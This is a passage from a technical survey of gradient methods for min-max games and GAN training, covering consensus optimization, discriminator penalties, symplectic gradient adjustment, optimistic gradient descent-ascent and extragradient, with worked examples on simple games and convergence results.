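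This happens because the penalty turns a real eigenvalue λ without rotation into λ + γλ², which enlarges big eigenvalues much more than small ones. Nie and Patel argue that consensus optimization fixes the rotation but makes such imbalances worse. They tested it with γ = 10 and η = 0.001 on a GAN with a linear discriminator and a generator that only shifts a cloud of random points towards a target cloud with standard deviation 0.2. With the target 4 units from the origin, the oscillations disappeared, but the generator converged very slowly. Their formulas give two eigenvalues associated with the direction of the target, about 8 and 0.03 under GDA and about 656 and 0.04 with the penalty.

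The generator diverged when the target was 6 units away because the step size η was too large. At that distance, the largest eigenvalue is about 3,270, which requires η to be below 0.0006.

Mescheder and colleagues report a related problem in deep networks, where they found the method less stable. They attribute this to the gradients having very different scales, so no single γ suits them all.

### Computing the penalty from mini-batches

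To compute Jᵀv, a program computes v by backpropagation and keeps a record of the calculation. It then forms L = ½‖v‖² and backpropagates through that record, which gives ∇L = Jᵀv. Common deep-learning libraries support this technique, called double backpropagation.

Training normally estimates v from a small random batch of B examples. The average v_B of their gradients is an unbiased estimate of v, but squaring it introduces a bias, because noise adds to the squared length on average:

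```
expected ½‖v_B‖²  =  L + (variance of one example's gradient) / (2B)
```

The extra term would have no effect if the variance were the same everywhere, because its gradient would be zero. When the variance depends on the weights, the players also drift towards weights with less noisy gradients. For example, suppose a single player trains on equal numbers of examples with gradients 2x − 1 and −1. The average gradient is x − 1, so the minimum is at x = 1, but the variance is x². With γ = 10, the biased method settles on average at x = 0.52 for batches of one example and at 0.986 for batches of 64.

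Mescheder and colleagues found that 64 examples usually sufficed. They also give a correction, which they credit to a blog post by Ferenc Huszár. It estimates the variance from the same batch and subtracts it:

```
½‖v_B‖²  −  (sum of ‖v_i − v_B‖² over the batch) / (2B(B − 1))
```

Another way to get an unbiased estimate of the gradient of L is to draw two independent batches, so that neither batch's noise is multiplied by itself. *Riemannian Hamiltonian methods for min-max optimization on manifolds* (2022) does this with two samples.

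Removing the bias still leaves noise in the updates. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent and Consensus Optimization for Smooth Games* (2021) gives the first convergence guarantees for consensus optimization with noisy gradients. These guarantees require L to satisfy a weakened form of strong convexity. Smooth bilinear games meet this condition, but GANs may not.

### The Dirac-GAN

The 2018 paper by Mescheder and colleagues reduces a GAN to one weight per player. All the real data sit at the number 0. The generator outputs a single number x, and the discriminator gives a sample s the score y·s, where a high score means "probably generated". With φ(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), the standard GAN objective becomes

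```
f(x, y)  =  φ(xy) + φ(0)
```

The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The slope of φ at zero is ½, so near the equilibrium the game is approximately f = xy/2. J has zeros on the diagonal and ½ and −½ off it, so its eigenvalues are ±i/2. GDA therefore spirals outward, as it does on f = xy.

The example also suggests why such eigenvalues arise in GANs. Suppose the generator has already reached the correct answer, x = 0. Real and generated samples are then identical, so the discriminator's gradient is zero for any y and does not flatten its score. But unless y is zero, the slope of the score still pushes the generator away from x = 0.

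Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same thing happens with natural images, which fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pictures. The data do not determine how the discriminator's score should slope at right angles to that region. But *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2017) proves that small enough gradient steps do converge locally for the original GAN objective under certain conditions. One is that every generator near the equilibrium produces exactly the same range of samples as the real data. The Dirac-GAN violates this condition, since moving x even slightly produces a sample that never occurs in the data.

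In the Dirac-GAN, JᵀJ is a quarter of the identity, so consensus optimization changes the eigenvalues from ±i/2 to γ/4 ± i/2. With γ = 2, the eigenvalues are ½ ± ½i and the step size limit is 2. A step size of 1 shrinks a small displacement by 29% per step.

### Penalties on the discriminator alone

A penalty on one of the two gradients is already enough to stabilise the Dirac-GAN. Nagarajan and Kolter penalise the discriminator's gradient, ½γ‖∇_y f‖², but add the penalty only to the generator's loss. The x-direction gains the mixed term γ(D_xy f)∇_y f, and the y-direction does not change. This gives the generator some foresight, because

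```
f(x, y + (γ/2)∇_y f)  ≈  f(x, y) + (γ/2)‖∇_y f‖²
```

The generator therefore roughly minimises the value that f will have after the discriminator's next step, if that step has size γ/2. Nagarajan and Kolter prove local convergence under the conditions of their earlier result if γ is below 1 divided by the largest curvature of f in the discriminator's parameters.

Mescheder and colleagues tried the opposite arrangement in 2017, adding γL only to the discriminator's loss, to test whether consensus optimization works simply by smoothing the discriminator. This version usually did worse in their image experiments, so smoothing is probably not the whole explanation.

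Mescheder et al. (2018) penalise the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the sample instead of the weights. Their R1 penalty is γ/2 times the average squared norm of this gradient at real samples, and R2 is the same quantity at generated samples. Either penalty is added only to the discriminator's loss. In the Dirac-GAN, the gradient is the discriminator's weight y, so both penalties equal γy²/2 and add γ to the loss's second derivative in y. This term damps the discriminator directly, and it also damps the generator because the rotation couples the two players.

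| Penalty | Added to the loss of | Eigenvalues in the Dirac-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | ±i/2 |
| γL (consensus optimization) | both players | γ/4 ± i/2 |
| ½γ‖∇_y f‖² | generator | γ/8 ± √(γ²/64 − ¼) |
| γL | discriminator | γ/8 ± √(γ²/64 − ¼) |
| R1 or R2 | discriminator | γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼) |

With R1, the rotation disappears at γ = 1, where both eigenvalues are ½. Larger values of γ slow the generator down. At γ = 10, the discriminator returns to zero so quickly that it hardly guides the generator, and the eigenvalues are about 9.97 and 0.025.

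Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with R1 or R2 converges locally even when the data fill only a thin region. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from them. Neither penalty enters the generator's loss, so neither can reverse the generator's gradient the way a large γ can in consensus optimization. But R1 and R2 require a player that scores samples, as in a GAN, while L is defined for any differentiable game.

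## Symplectic gradient adjustment, which corrects only rotation

Consensus optimization corrects the plain gradient step with both parts of the Jacobian. The mixed part damps the rotation, but the pure part can reverse a player's gradient. Symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA) keeps the mixed part and drops the pure one. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues proposed the method in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018), and Letcher and colleagues extended its theory a year later. They argue that only the antisymmetric part A of the Jacobian stops gradient steps from converging. If A is zero, the players are all descending the same function.

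### Two kinds of game that are easy to solve

The argument starts from two extreme cases. The first is a potential game, where A is zero everywhere, so J is symmetric. The game gradient v is then the ordinary gradient of a single function φ, called the potential, and GDA is gradient descent on φ.

In a Hamiltonian game, S is zero everywhere. The name comes from classical mechanics, where a system's total energy, the Hamiltonian, stays constant as the system moves. The constant quantity in a Hamiltonian game is L = ½‖v‖², which consensus optimization uses as its penalty. Its gradient is Jᵀv, which here equals Aᵀv, and vᵀAᵀv is always zero. The players therefore move at right angles to the gradient of L, so infinitely small steps leave L unchanged.

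On f = xy, the game gradient is (y, −x), so L = ½(x² + y²). Under gradient flow, x changes at rate −y and y at rate x, which gives

```
rate of change of x² + y²  =  2x(−y) + 2y(x)  =  0
```

The players circle the origin at a constant distance. Descent on L instead moves along −(x, y), straight to the solution. Letcher and colleagues prove that descent on L finds a solution in every Hamiltonian game where J is invertible and L grows without limit far from the origin.

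A zero-sum game need not be Hamiltonian. If x minimises f = x² + y² and y maximises it, then v = (2x, −2y), which is the gradient of φ = x² − y², so this is a potential game. A min-max game is a potential game only if f is a function of x plus a function of y, so that neither player affects the other's gradient, and it is Hamiltonian only if f is bilinear, apart from linear terms. Most min-max games satisfy neither condition.

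### The correction

The two cases call for different directions: v in a potential game and Aᵀv in a Hamiltonian one. Since Aᵀv is zero in a potential game, a single formula can cover both:

```
new z  =  z − η (v + γAᵀv)
```

Transposing A flips its sign, so the two corrected directions compare as follows:

```
consensus optimization:    v  +  γSv  −  γAv
SGA:                       v          −  γAv
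```

In derivatives of f, the SGA direction is

```
x:      ∇_x f  +  γ (D_xy f) ∇_y f
y:     −∇_y f  +  γ (D_yx f) ∇_x f
```

Each player therefore penalises only the size of the other's gradient, as the generator does under Nagarajan and Kolter's penalty. On bilinear games, the pure second derivatives that SGA drops are already zero, so SGA and consensus optimization are identical.

The correction is always perpendicular to v, so adding it to v can never cancel v. SGA therefore stops only where v is zero, as Vater and colleagues note. Consensus optimization can also stop where v is not zero. With a single player, for example, it stops wherever the curvature is −1/γ, because the factor 1 + γ × curvature is zero there.

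For the example f = (a/2)x² + cxy − (a/2)y², SGA changes the eigenvalues from a ± ic to

```
(a + γc²)  ±  ic(1 − γa)
```

The interaction c now adds to the real part of the eigenvalues. A direction without interaction keeps its eigenvalue λ, whereas consensus optimization would change it to λ + γλ². Letcher and colleagues tested a game with a = 1 and c = 10, where GDA converges only for η below about 0.02. GDA converged very slowly at η = 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged rapidly at 0.1. SGA converged faster at the first two step sizes and began to overshoot only at 0.1. These results fit the formula for a moderate γ such as 0.1, which gives eigenvalues of 11 ± 9i and a step limit of about 0.11.

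### The same rule from the curl

Gemp and Mahadevan (2018), in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities*, independently found the same correction and called it "Crossing-the-Curl". They compare GDA to a person riding a merry-go-round, who should walk at right angles to the direction of travel to reach the centre. In three dimensions, the curl of a vector field gives the axis of its rotation, and the cross product of that axis with v gives a direction perpendicular to both. In matrix form, this direction is −½(J − Jᵀ)v, or −Av, and the formula works in any number of dimensions.

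They also relate the adjustment to the extragradient method, which takes a trial step, computes the gradient there and uses it to move from the original point. For a trial step of size γ, that gradient is approximately v − γJv. The extragradient correction is therefore proportional to −Jv = −Sv − Av, while the consensus correction is proportional to Jᵀv = Sv − Av. Averaging −Jv and Jᵀv cancels the S terms and leaves −Av. Letcher and colleagues also compute the adjustment this way, as half the difference between Jᵀv and Jv, which takes two Hessian-vector products.

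Gemp and Mahadevan analyse a simplified GAN with a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator. They show convergence to the equilibrium with high probability, and not only from nearby starting points. This guarantee is stronger than that of Letcher and colleagues, but it covers a much narrower class of games.

### Five requirements

Letcher and colleagues justify SGA by listing what a corrected direction should do. In the first three rows of the table, a direction "agrees with" a vector if their inner product is a positive constant times the vector's squared length. The last two rows concern the angle between the corrected direction and the gradient of L. The smaller this angle, the more directly the step reduces the game gradient.

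| Requirement | Plain v | Consensus | SGA, γ > 0 | SGA with the sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with v in every game | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Agrees with the gradient of φ in potential games | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Agrees with the gradient of L in Hamiltonian games | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Where S is positive definite, the angle is no larger than for v | yes | yes | not always | yes |
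| Where S is negative definite, the angle is no smaller than for v | yes | no | not always | yes |

Plain gradient steps fail only the third requirement, which is the problem already diagnosed. Consensus optimization fails the second because its pure part can turn descent on φ into ascent.

The first requirement applies to both players taken together, so one of them may still move against its own interest. For example, when f = xy and γ = 1, the x-player's direction at the point (1, −0.1) is y + x = 0.9, so x decreases. Because y is negative, this raises f, which the x-player is supposed to minimise. Letcher and colleagues accept this because they care about reaching a good resting point, such as a generator that makes good images, and not about the players' losses along the way.

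### How large γ can be

At a resting point, the matrix to test is (I − γA)J. For any real vector u,

```
uᵀ(I − γA)Ju  =  uᵀSu  +  γ (Su)·(Au)  +  γ‖Au‖²
```

At a local Nash equilibrium of a min-max game, the first and last terms cannot be negative, but the middle one can. Letcher and colleagues show that the other two outweigh it if J is invertible and

```
0  <  γ  <  4/κ,      κ = largest eigenvalue of S − smallest eigenvalue of S
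```

SGA then converges from nearby starting points if η is small enough. Dropping the pure part introduces an upper limit on γ that consensus optimization does not need. If S is a multiple of the identity, the middle term is zero and any positive γ works. The limit is also stricter than necessary in some other games, such as those with one variable per player. There, the matrix (I − γA)J has a positive trace and determinant at such a point for every γ > 0, so both eigenvalues have positive real parts.

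Vater and colleagues add explicit bounds on the step size. They prove that if f is quadratic and S is positive definite, SGA converges from every starting point when γ is below twice the smallest eigenvalue of S divided by the square of the largest, and η is below a limit they calculate. For the game with eigenvalues 0.1 ± 10i and γ = 0.1, their formula allows any η up to 0.05, about half the true limit. In games that are not quadratic, A changes from point to point and the guarantee holds only near the equilibrium.

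### Choosing the sign of γ

A positive γ pulls the players towards a resting point even when they should leave it. With a = −0.1 and c = 10 in the example above, the origin is the worst choice for both players, and GDA moves away from it. Under SGA, the real part is −0.1 + 100γ, so any γ above 0.001 makes the origin attracting. Consensus optimization fails in almost the same way here, because the mixed part causes the failure.

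Letcher and colleagues therefore let γ change sign during training, depending on two inner products:

```
first:     v · ∇L       =  vᵀSv
second:    (Aᵀv) · ∇L   =  vᵀASv + ‖Av‖²
```

The first is positive near a point where S is positive definite and negative near one where S is negative definite, so its sign shows whether plain gradient steps are approaching a resting point or leaving it. The second is positive if subtracting Aᵀv makes the game gradient smaller, and negative if it makes it larger. γ takes the sign of their product. The correction then bends nearby steps towards an attracting point and away from a repelling one.

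In the example, the two products are a‖v‖² and c²‖v‖², so γ takes the sign of a and the correction strengthens the existing effect of S. The wrong sign can also drive players away from a good solution. With a = 0.1, c = 10 and γ = −0.1, the real part is −9.9, so the players leave an equilibrium that small plain gradient steps would have reached.

The rule needs an extra convention for Hamiltonian games, where the product has no sign because vᵀSv is always zero. The published algorithm divides the product by the number of parameters and adds 0.1 before taking the sign, which makes γ positive in these games. But this offset also weakens the protection against bad points. The product shrinks with the fourth power of the distance to a resting point, so the offset makes γ positive close enough to any resting point. With a = −0.1 and c = 1, this happens within about 1.2 of the origin. The algorithm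 sets γ to 1 there, the real part becomes 0.9, and small steps lead both players to their worst choice.

Saddle points, where S has both positive and negative eigenvalues, are even harder because the sign of vᵀSv depends on where the players are. For these, Letcher and colleagues prove only that, with small enough γ and η and a random starting point, SGA almost never converges to a point where J has an eigenvalue with negative real part. Gemp and Mahadevan also warn that their correction can make an unstable point attracting or turn an attracting point into a saddle.

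### Players with separate losses

If the second player minimises its own loss g instead of −f, A contains only half the difference between the two mixed blocks, ½(D_xy f − D_xy g). SGA can then leave some or all of the interaction uncorrected.

In the earlier example f = x² + 3xy, g = y² + 3xy, A is zero, so SGA is the same as plain gradient descent for each player:

```
( new x )     ( 1 − 2η    −3η   ) ( x )
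( new y )  =  (  −3η     1 − 2η ) ( y )
```

The origin is a Nash equilibrium, but from (ε, −ε), each step multiplies the distance to it by 1 + η, whatever γ is.

Vater and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the claim that gradient steps always converge in potential games. The potential φ = x² + 3xy + y² equals −ε² at (ε, −ε), so it falls without limit along that line. Since f and g are both −2ε² there, both players gain by leaving the equilibrium together, although neither can gain by leaving it on its own.

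Letcher and colleagues had already discussed a similar game, in which both players minimise xy. They concluded that a Nash equilibrium is the wrong goal in such games and aimed instead for "stable fixed points", where v is zero, S has no negative eigenvalue and J is invertible. By that standard, the steps should leave the origin. Letcher and colleagues' diagnosis is therefore sounder for players who want to descend a common potential than for players who want a Nash equilibrium. This conflict does not arise in min-max games, because every local Nash equilibrium with an invertible J is also a stable fixed point.

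SGA can also make the opposite error, because A can be non-zero in a game with no cycling. Vater and colleagues test a game with f = (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)² and g = (x − 1)² + (y − 1)². The y-player's best choice is y = 1 for every value of x. At the equilibrium (1, 1), the eigenvalues of J are 802 and 2, both real, so there is no rotation. But D_xy f is −400x and D_xy g is zero, so SGA still adds −200γx∇_x f to the y-player's direction. A measures the asymmetry in the players' influence on each other, which coincides with rotation only in some games.

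### Estimating the mixed derivatives from past gradients

Vater and colleagues also propose a version of SGA that never computes second derivatives. It estimates them from how the gradients change between steps, using a technique from quasi-Newton optimization. For the x-player, the method stores a matrix μ that approximates the derivatives of ∇_x f in all variables. After a step s, it compares the actual change in ∇_x f with the predicted change μs and corrects the matrix:

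```
new μ  =  μ + (change in ∇_x f − μs) sᵀ / (sᵀs)
```

The new matrix matches the last gradient change exactly and leaves the predictions for directions perpendicular to s unchanged. A second matrix does the same for ∇_y g. The method takes the mixed blocks M and N from the two matrices, puts ½(M − Nᵀ) in the upper right block of its estimate of A, and then takes an ordinary SGA step.

For f = xy with η = 0.5, γ = 1, a start at (1, 0) and both matrices initially zero, the first step is plain GDA and leads to (1, 0.5). Only y has moved, so this step shows how ∇_x f depends on y but not how ∇_y f depends on x. The method's estimate of the interaction is now 0.5, half the true value of 1. The next step leads to (0.5, 0.875) and raises the estimate to 0.82.

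The main theorem guarantees convergence at a geometric rate if the players start close to a stable Nash equilibrium and the initial matrix estimates are close to the true derivatives there. Suitable γ and η exist whenever S is positive definite at the equilibrium. Each step can increase the error in the estimates by at most a constant times the distance to the equilibrium. These distances shrink geometrically, so the total error stays bounded, and the proof does not require the estimates to become exact.

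The experiments start from random matrices, which the theorem does not cover. In one test with separate losses and 50 variables per player, the low-rank method needed about 148 steps, compared with 187 for exact SGA and 182 for GDA. Better knowledge of A probably doesn't explain the difference, because the same method took 186 steps when it started from the exact derivatives. GDA still finished in less than half the time of the low-rank method, because each of its steps took about a third as long.

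"Low-rank" refers only to the size of each correction. The method stores the matrices in full, which is impractical for large networks. Exact SGA does not need to store them. Vater and colleagues report large time savings for a small neural network, but they compare against a version of SGA that unnecessarily writes out the mixed blocks.

*Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization* (Foglia, Pisani and Colao, 2025) solves the storage problem by keeping only the most recent steps and gradient changes and computing the required products directly from them. It replaces each player's own curvature with a small constant. With random batches, the gradient can also change because the examples did, so the paper proposes evaluating both gradients on the same batch or averaging the changes over time. In its GAN test on handwritten digits, however, changing γ hardly affected image quality,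 even at γ = 0, so the rotation correction probably contributed little.

SGA applies to any number of players, since any J splits into S and A. *MultiLRSGA* (Foglia, Colao and Borzì, 2026) extends the low-rank estimate to this setting. Each of h players keeps a matrix that estimates the derivatives of its own gradient, and the block of A linking players i and j is half the difference between their estimates. If every player's matrix has an error of at most δ, the error in A is at most (h − 1)δ. The local convergence theorem still holds, but more players require a smaller product of η and γ. In the only test, which has three players with four variables in total, both the new method and plain gradient steps converged, but the new method converged faster and oscillated less.

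## Optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which reuses the previous gradient

The low-rank versions of SGA estimate the mixed derivatives from many past gradients, whereas optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) uses only the most recent past gradient and stores no matrix. In GDA, each player responds to the opponent's last position while the opponent is also moving, so every response is one move late. To correct for this delay, a player should step along the gradient it will face next.

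The players don't know the next gradient, but they can extrapolate. If the game gradient has just changed by v(now) − v(before), a simple guess is that it will change by the same amount again, which gives 2v(now) − v(before). The update is therefore

```
new point  =  old point − 2η v(now) + η v(before)
```

Each step needs one new gradient per player, as in GDA, plus memory for the old one. The first step has no old gradient, so one can set v(before) = v(now) and take a plain GDA step. Optax, an optimiser library for JAX, includes the rule as a standard option. Its *Optimistic Gradient Descent in a Bilinear Min-Max Problem* demonstrates the rule on f = xy.

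How well the previous gradient predicts the next one depends on how predictable the opponent is. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) therefore recommends training the two networks equally often. If the discriminator takes five steps for each generator step, a common practice at the time, the generator's previous gradient is a much worse predictor of its next one.

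### Four steps on f = xy

On f = xy the game gradient is (y, −x). With η = 0.2 and a start at (1, 0), the first step of both rules leads to (1, 0.2). The game gradient there is (0.2, −1), and at the start it was (0, −1). The second steps are

```
GDA:     (1, 0.2) − 0.2 × (0.2, −1)                    =  (0.96, 0.4)
OGDA:    (1, 0.2) − 0.4 × (0.2, −1) + 0.2 × (0, −1)    =  (0.92, 0.4)
```

The x-player's gradient has risen from 0 to 0.2, so OGDA steps as if it were already 0.4. That is exactly the gradient x faces at the new point, where y = 0.4. Two more steps give:

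| Step | GDA | Distance from the origin | OGDA | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 1.020 | (1, 0.2) | 1.020 |
| 2 | (0.96, 0.4) | 1.040 | (0.92, 0.4) | 1.003 |
| 3 | (0.88, 0.592) | 1.061 | (0.8, 0.568) | 0.981 |
| 4 | (0.762, 0.768) | 1.082 | (0.653, 0.704) | 0.960 |

Under both rules, the iterates spiral around the origin. With OGDA, their distance from the origin eventually falls by 2.1% per step, halving about every 33 steps, while with GDA it grows by 2% per step.

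### The second derivatives in the difference

The OGDA direction is v(now) plus the latest change in v. For a short step, this change is roughly J times the last step, which was approximately −ηv. Hence

```
2v(now) − v(before)  =  v + [v(now) − v(before)]  ≈  v + J(−ηv)  =  v − ηJv
```

Since J = S + A, the correction −ηJv equals −ηSv − ηAv, and in derivatives of f the direction is

```
         plain         mixed part             pure part
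x:       ∇_x f    +  η (D_xy f) ∇_y f   −  η (D_xx f) ∇_x f
y:      −∇_y f    +  η (D_yx f) ∇_x f   −  η (D_yy f) ∇_y f
```

The mixed part is the SGA correction with γ = η. The pure part has the opposite sign from the pure part in consensus optimization, so it shortens a player's steps where that player's loss curves upwards and lengthens them where it curves downwards. The mixed part can also make OGDA converge to points that GDA would leave.

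The user can't choose the correction weight separately from η in the basic rule. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, study a version that allows it:

```
new point  =  old point − α v(now) − β [v(now) − v(before)]
```

The same expansion turns the update into a step of size α along v − βJv, so β is the weight on the correction. The method is proven to converge on bilinear games with an invertible interaction matrix when α is suitably small and β is slightly below α. On f = xy, the expansion allows a wider range of β. The plain step increases the squared distance from the origin by a fraction of about α², and the correction reduces it by a fraction of about 2αβ. For small steps, any β above α/2 therefore makes the iterates spiral inwards.

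The approximation v − ηJv relies on three conditions. First, the step must be small enough that v changes by only a small fraction of its length. This holds if ηL is well below 1, where L is the largest rate at which v changes with distance. Second, J must be nearly constant over the last step. Third, both gradients should come from the same batch of examples, as in the low-rank versions of SGA.

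For a single player with f = (a/2)x², the approximate rule matches OGDA closely when steps are small but not when they are larger. At ηa = 0.1, the approximate rule multiplies the distance by 0.91 per step, and OGDA's multiplier is 0.9099. At ηa = 0.7, the approximate rule still converges, with multiplier 0.79, but OGDA diverges. Because OGDA's update also depends on the previous point, it has a second multiplier for each eigenvalue. This multiplier is about −ηa for small steps, so it has little effect, but at ηa = 0.7 it is −1.06, which causes the divergence. OGDA converges here only for η below 2/(3a), a third of the limit for plain gradient descent.

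### Extragradient and the proximal point method

The extragradient method gets approximately the same direction, v − ηJv, from a trial step:

```
trial point  =  old point − η v(old point)
new point    =  old point − η v(trial point)
```

Extragradient does not reuse gradients from earlier steps, so its estimate does not depend on how predictable the last step was, but it needs two new gradients per player for each step.

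Both rules approximate the proximal point method, which uses the gradient at the point where the step ends:

```
new point  =  old point − η v(new point)
```

The new point appears on both sides, so each step requires solving an equation. Equivalently, each step solves the original game with (1/2η)‖x − old x‖² added to f and (1/2η)‖y − old y‖² subtracted, which penalises both players for moving far. If f is convex-concave, this modified game has exactly one solution. For a general f, it can be as hard to solve as the original game.

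On f = xy the equation is easy. Solving it for the new x and y gives the GDA step divided by 1 + η²:

```
new x  =  (x − ηy) / (1 + η²)
new y  =  (y + ηx) / (1 + η²)
```

A GDA step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², so a proximal step divides it by 1 + η². This is a contraction for every positive η, however large. At η = 0.2 the cheaper rules come very close to it:

| Rule | New gradients per player | Squared distance multiplied by |
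|---|---|---|
| GDA | 1 | 1.04 |
| Proximal point | solves an equation | 0.9615 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.9616 |
| OGDA | 1 | 0.958 (in the long run) |

Mokhtari and colleagues show that, for any smooth f, one step of OGDA or extragradient ends at the same place as a proximal step from the same point, up to an error that shrinks faster than η². GDA's error is of order η², as large as the outward drift that needs correcting. The result for OGDA assumes that the previous step was also close to a proximal step, so it fails at the start, where OGDA takes a plain GDA step. The resemblance also ends when η is large, since the proximal point method converges on bilinear games at any step size, while OGDA and extragradient converge only when η is small enough.

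### From Popov to GANs

OGDA is much older than GANs. *Generalized Optimistic Methods for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems* (2022) traces it and extragradient to two repairs of the Arrow–Hurwicz method, an early name for GDA. Korpelevich added the trial step in 1976, and Popov proposed the optimistic rule in 1980. Popov's version keeps two sequences of points, z and w:

```
w      =  z − η (gradient from the previous trial point)
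new z  =  z − η v(w)
```

This method is extragradient with an old gradient in place of the first new one, so it is also called the past-extragradient method, as *Sublinear Convergence Rates of Extragradient-Type Methods* (2023) notes. Without constraints, each trial point w equals the previous one minus 2η times the current gradient plus η times the previous gradient, which is exactly the OGDA update.

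The idea reappeared in online learning, where a player chooses repeatedly and learns its loss only after each choice. Chiang and colleagues analysed a special case in 2012, and Rakhlin and Sridharan introduced the general method, optimistic mirror descent, a year later. It allows any prediction M of the next gradient, and the player steps along

```
v(now)  +  M(for the next step)  −  M(for this step)
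```

The last term cancels the previous prediction, which v(now) replaces. Predicting that the next gradient will equal the current one gives OGDA. In 2015, Syrgkanis and colleagues showed that such predictions also help in games with more than two players. In 2017, Daskalakis and colleagues applied the method to GANs. They wanted the last point that the players visit to converge, whereas earlier work had mainly studied the average of the points.

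### The average and the last point

The average of the iterates can converge even if the iterates themselves never do. For example, alternating GDA on f = xy with η = 1 cycles through six points whose average is (0, 0), the exact solution.

In convex-concave games where the players' variables lie in bounded convex sets, the average iterate after T steps of GDA with step size proportional to 1/√T has an error of order 1/√T. Optimistic mirror descent improves this to 1/T. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) proves the same 1/T rate for the average iterates of OGDA and extragradient without requiring bounded sets, by treating both methods as proximal point steps with a small error.

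These proofs rely on convexity, which ensures that x's loss at the average of several points is no higher than the average of its losses at those points. This may not hold for neural networks. Daskalakis and colleagues discuss a small GAN in which the generator multiplies random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 by a weight V, to match data with variance V₀². Both V = V₀ and V = −V₀ match this variance exactly, but their average is V = 0, which makes the generator always output zero. People usually keep the weights from the end of training, so a guarantee for the last point applies to the network they would use.

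### Last-point guarantees with exact gradients

Popov had in fact already proved that the last point converges, for every convex-concave f with a solution, provided ηL is below 1/3. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, reproduces the proof and remarks that few later researchers knew of it, so they went on to prove weaker results. The argument bounds the change in the squared distance from z to any solution by

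```
− (1 − 2ηL) ‖new z − w‖²  −  (1 − ηL) ‖w − z‖²  +  ηL ‖z − previous w‖²
```

Only the last term is positive. But the previous step subtracted 1 − 2ηL times the same squared length, so its total coefficient over the two steps is −(1 − 3ηL), which is negative if ηL < 1/3. The gaps between z and w therefore shrink to zero, which can happen only near a solution. The proof also covers constraints, but it gives no convergence rate.

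Daskalakis and colleagues proved a more limited result for bilinear games f = xᵀBy. They scale B so that its largest singular value is at most 1, restrict the starting points and require a small η. Under these conditions, they show that OGDA ends up in a neighbourhood of the solutions, which is smaller for smaller η. On f = xy, the bound on the final squared distance is about 16η times the initial one. At η = 0.2 this factor is 3.2, so the bound doesn't show that OGDA gets any closer to the solution. Guaranteeing a final distance of 1% of the initial one requires η below 0.00000625, and the bound then guarantees it only after hundreds of billions of steps.

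The method is far better than that bound. Liang and Stokes proved that its last point converges exponentially fast if B is square and invertible. Their step size is 1/(2√2 σ_max), where σ_max is the largest singular value of B and σ_min the smallest, and the number of steps needed to get within ε of the solution is at most about

```
16 (σ_max / σ_min)² log(4√2 r / ε)
```

where r bounds the distance of the first two points from the solution. For f = xy with r = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 102 steps. A fixed step size now suffices for any accuracy. de Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, extended the result to every matrix B and found the exact rate. When there are many solutions, OGDA converges to the one nearest to its starting point.

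Exponential convergence also holds if f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, with curvature at least μ for each player. Mokhtari and colleagues show that the number of steps needed is then proportional to L/μ for OGDA and extragradient with η = 1/(4L). For GDA, it grows with (L/μ)² in the worst case.

When the variables are probabilities, as in rock-paper-scissors, players often use a multiplicative version of OGDA that rescales each probability by an exponential factor. Orabona proves that the last point of this version also converges for every smooth convex-concave f, again with ηL < 1/3, if all probabilities start positive. Popov's proof does not apply directly, because multiplicative steps can become tiny near a probability of zero even when the players are not near a solution. ChatGPT 5.5 helped find the missing argument. The result also gives no convergence rate, and earlier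 work by Cai and colleagues shows that convergence can be arbitrarily slow even in simple matrix games.

### Noisy gradients

When mini-batches make the gradients noisy, the last iterate of plain OGDA may not converge. Zheng, Li and So (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* that this can happen even on bilinear games, and that extragradient has the same problem.

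If each gradient contains independent noise with mean zero and variance s², smaller steps do not bring OGDA closer to the equilibrium of f = xy. Each noise term enters one step with weight −2η and the next with weight η, so its lasting effect is −η times the noise. This adds about η²s² per step to the expected squared distance from the equilibrium. Without noise, each step would reduce the squared distance by about η² times its current value. The two effects balance when the distance is about s, whatever the step size.

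If the players also have curvature a, the pull removes about 2ηa times the squared distance, and the balance moves to ηs²/(2a). Now smaller steps do reduce the error. Zheng and colleagues therefore add artificial curvature, as anchoring does, replacing f by

```
f  +  (τ/2)‖x‖²  −  (τ/2)‖y‖²
```

and run OGDA on the new game. Because this too moves the solution, τ must be small by the end. If the number of steps T is known in advance, they set τ = T^(−1/4), and the expected error of the last point falls as T^(−1/4). If it isn't, τ shrinks as t^(−1/5) during the run and so does their bound on the error. Both results assume a convex-concave f with a solution, a bounded L, and unbiased noise with bounded variance. The error is the total amount that the two players could gain by deviating within a bounded region.

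These rates are slow. Halving the error takes 16 times as many steps at the first rate and 32 times as many at the second, compared with four times as many for the usual 1/√T guarantee on the average.

Two months later, *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Kim and Alacaoglu, 2026) achieved a t^(−1/4) rate for constrained problems without knowing the number of steps in advance. It also let the noise variance grow with the squared distance from the start. But its method is anchored GDA, with step sizes proportional to t^(−3/4) and no optimistic term. A second version reaches t^(−1/2) by evaluating the same random sample at two points, which reduces the noise but requires more control over the data and a second gradient per step. For noisy convex-concave games, damping seems to matter more than predicting the opponent.

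### Harmonic games

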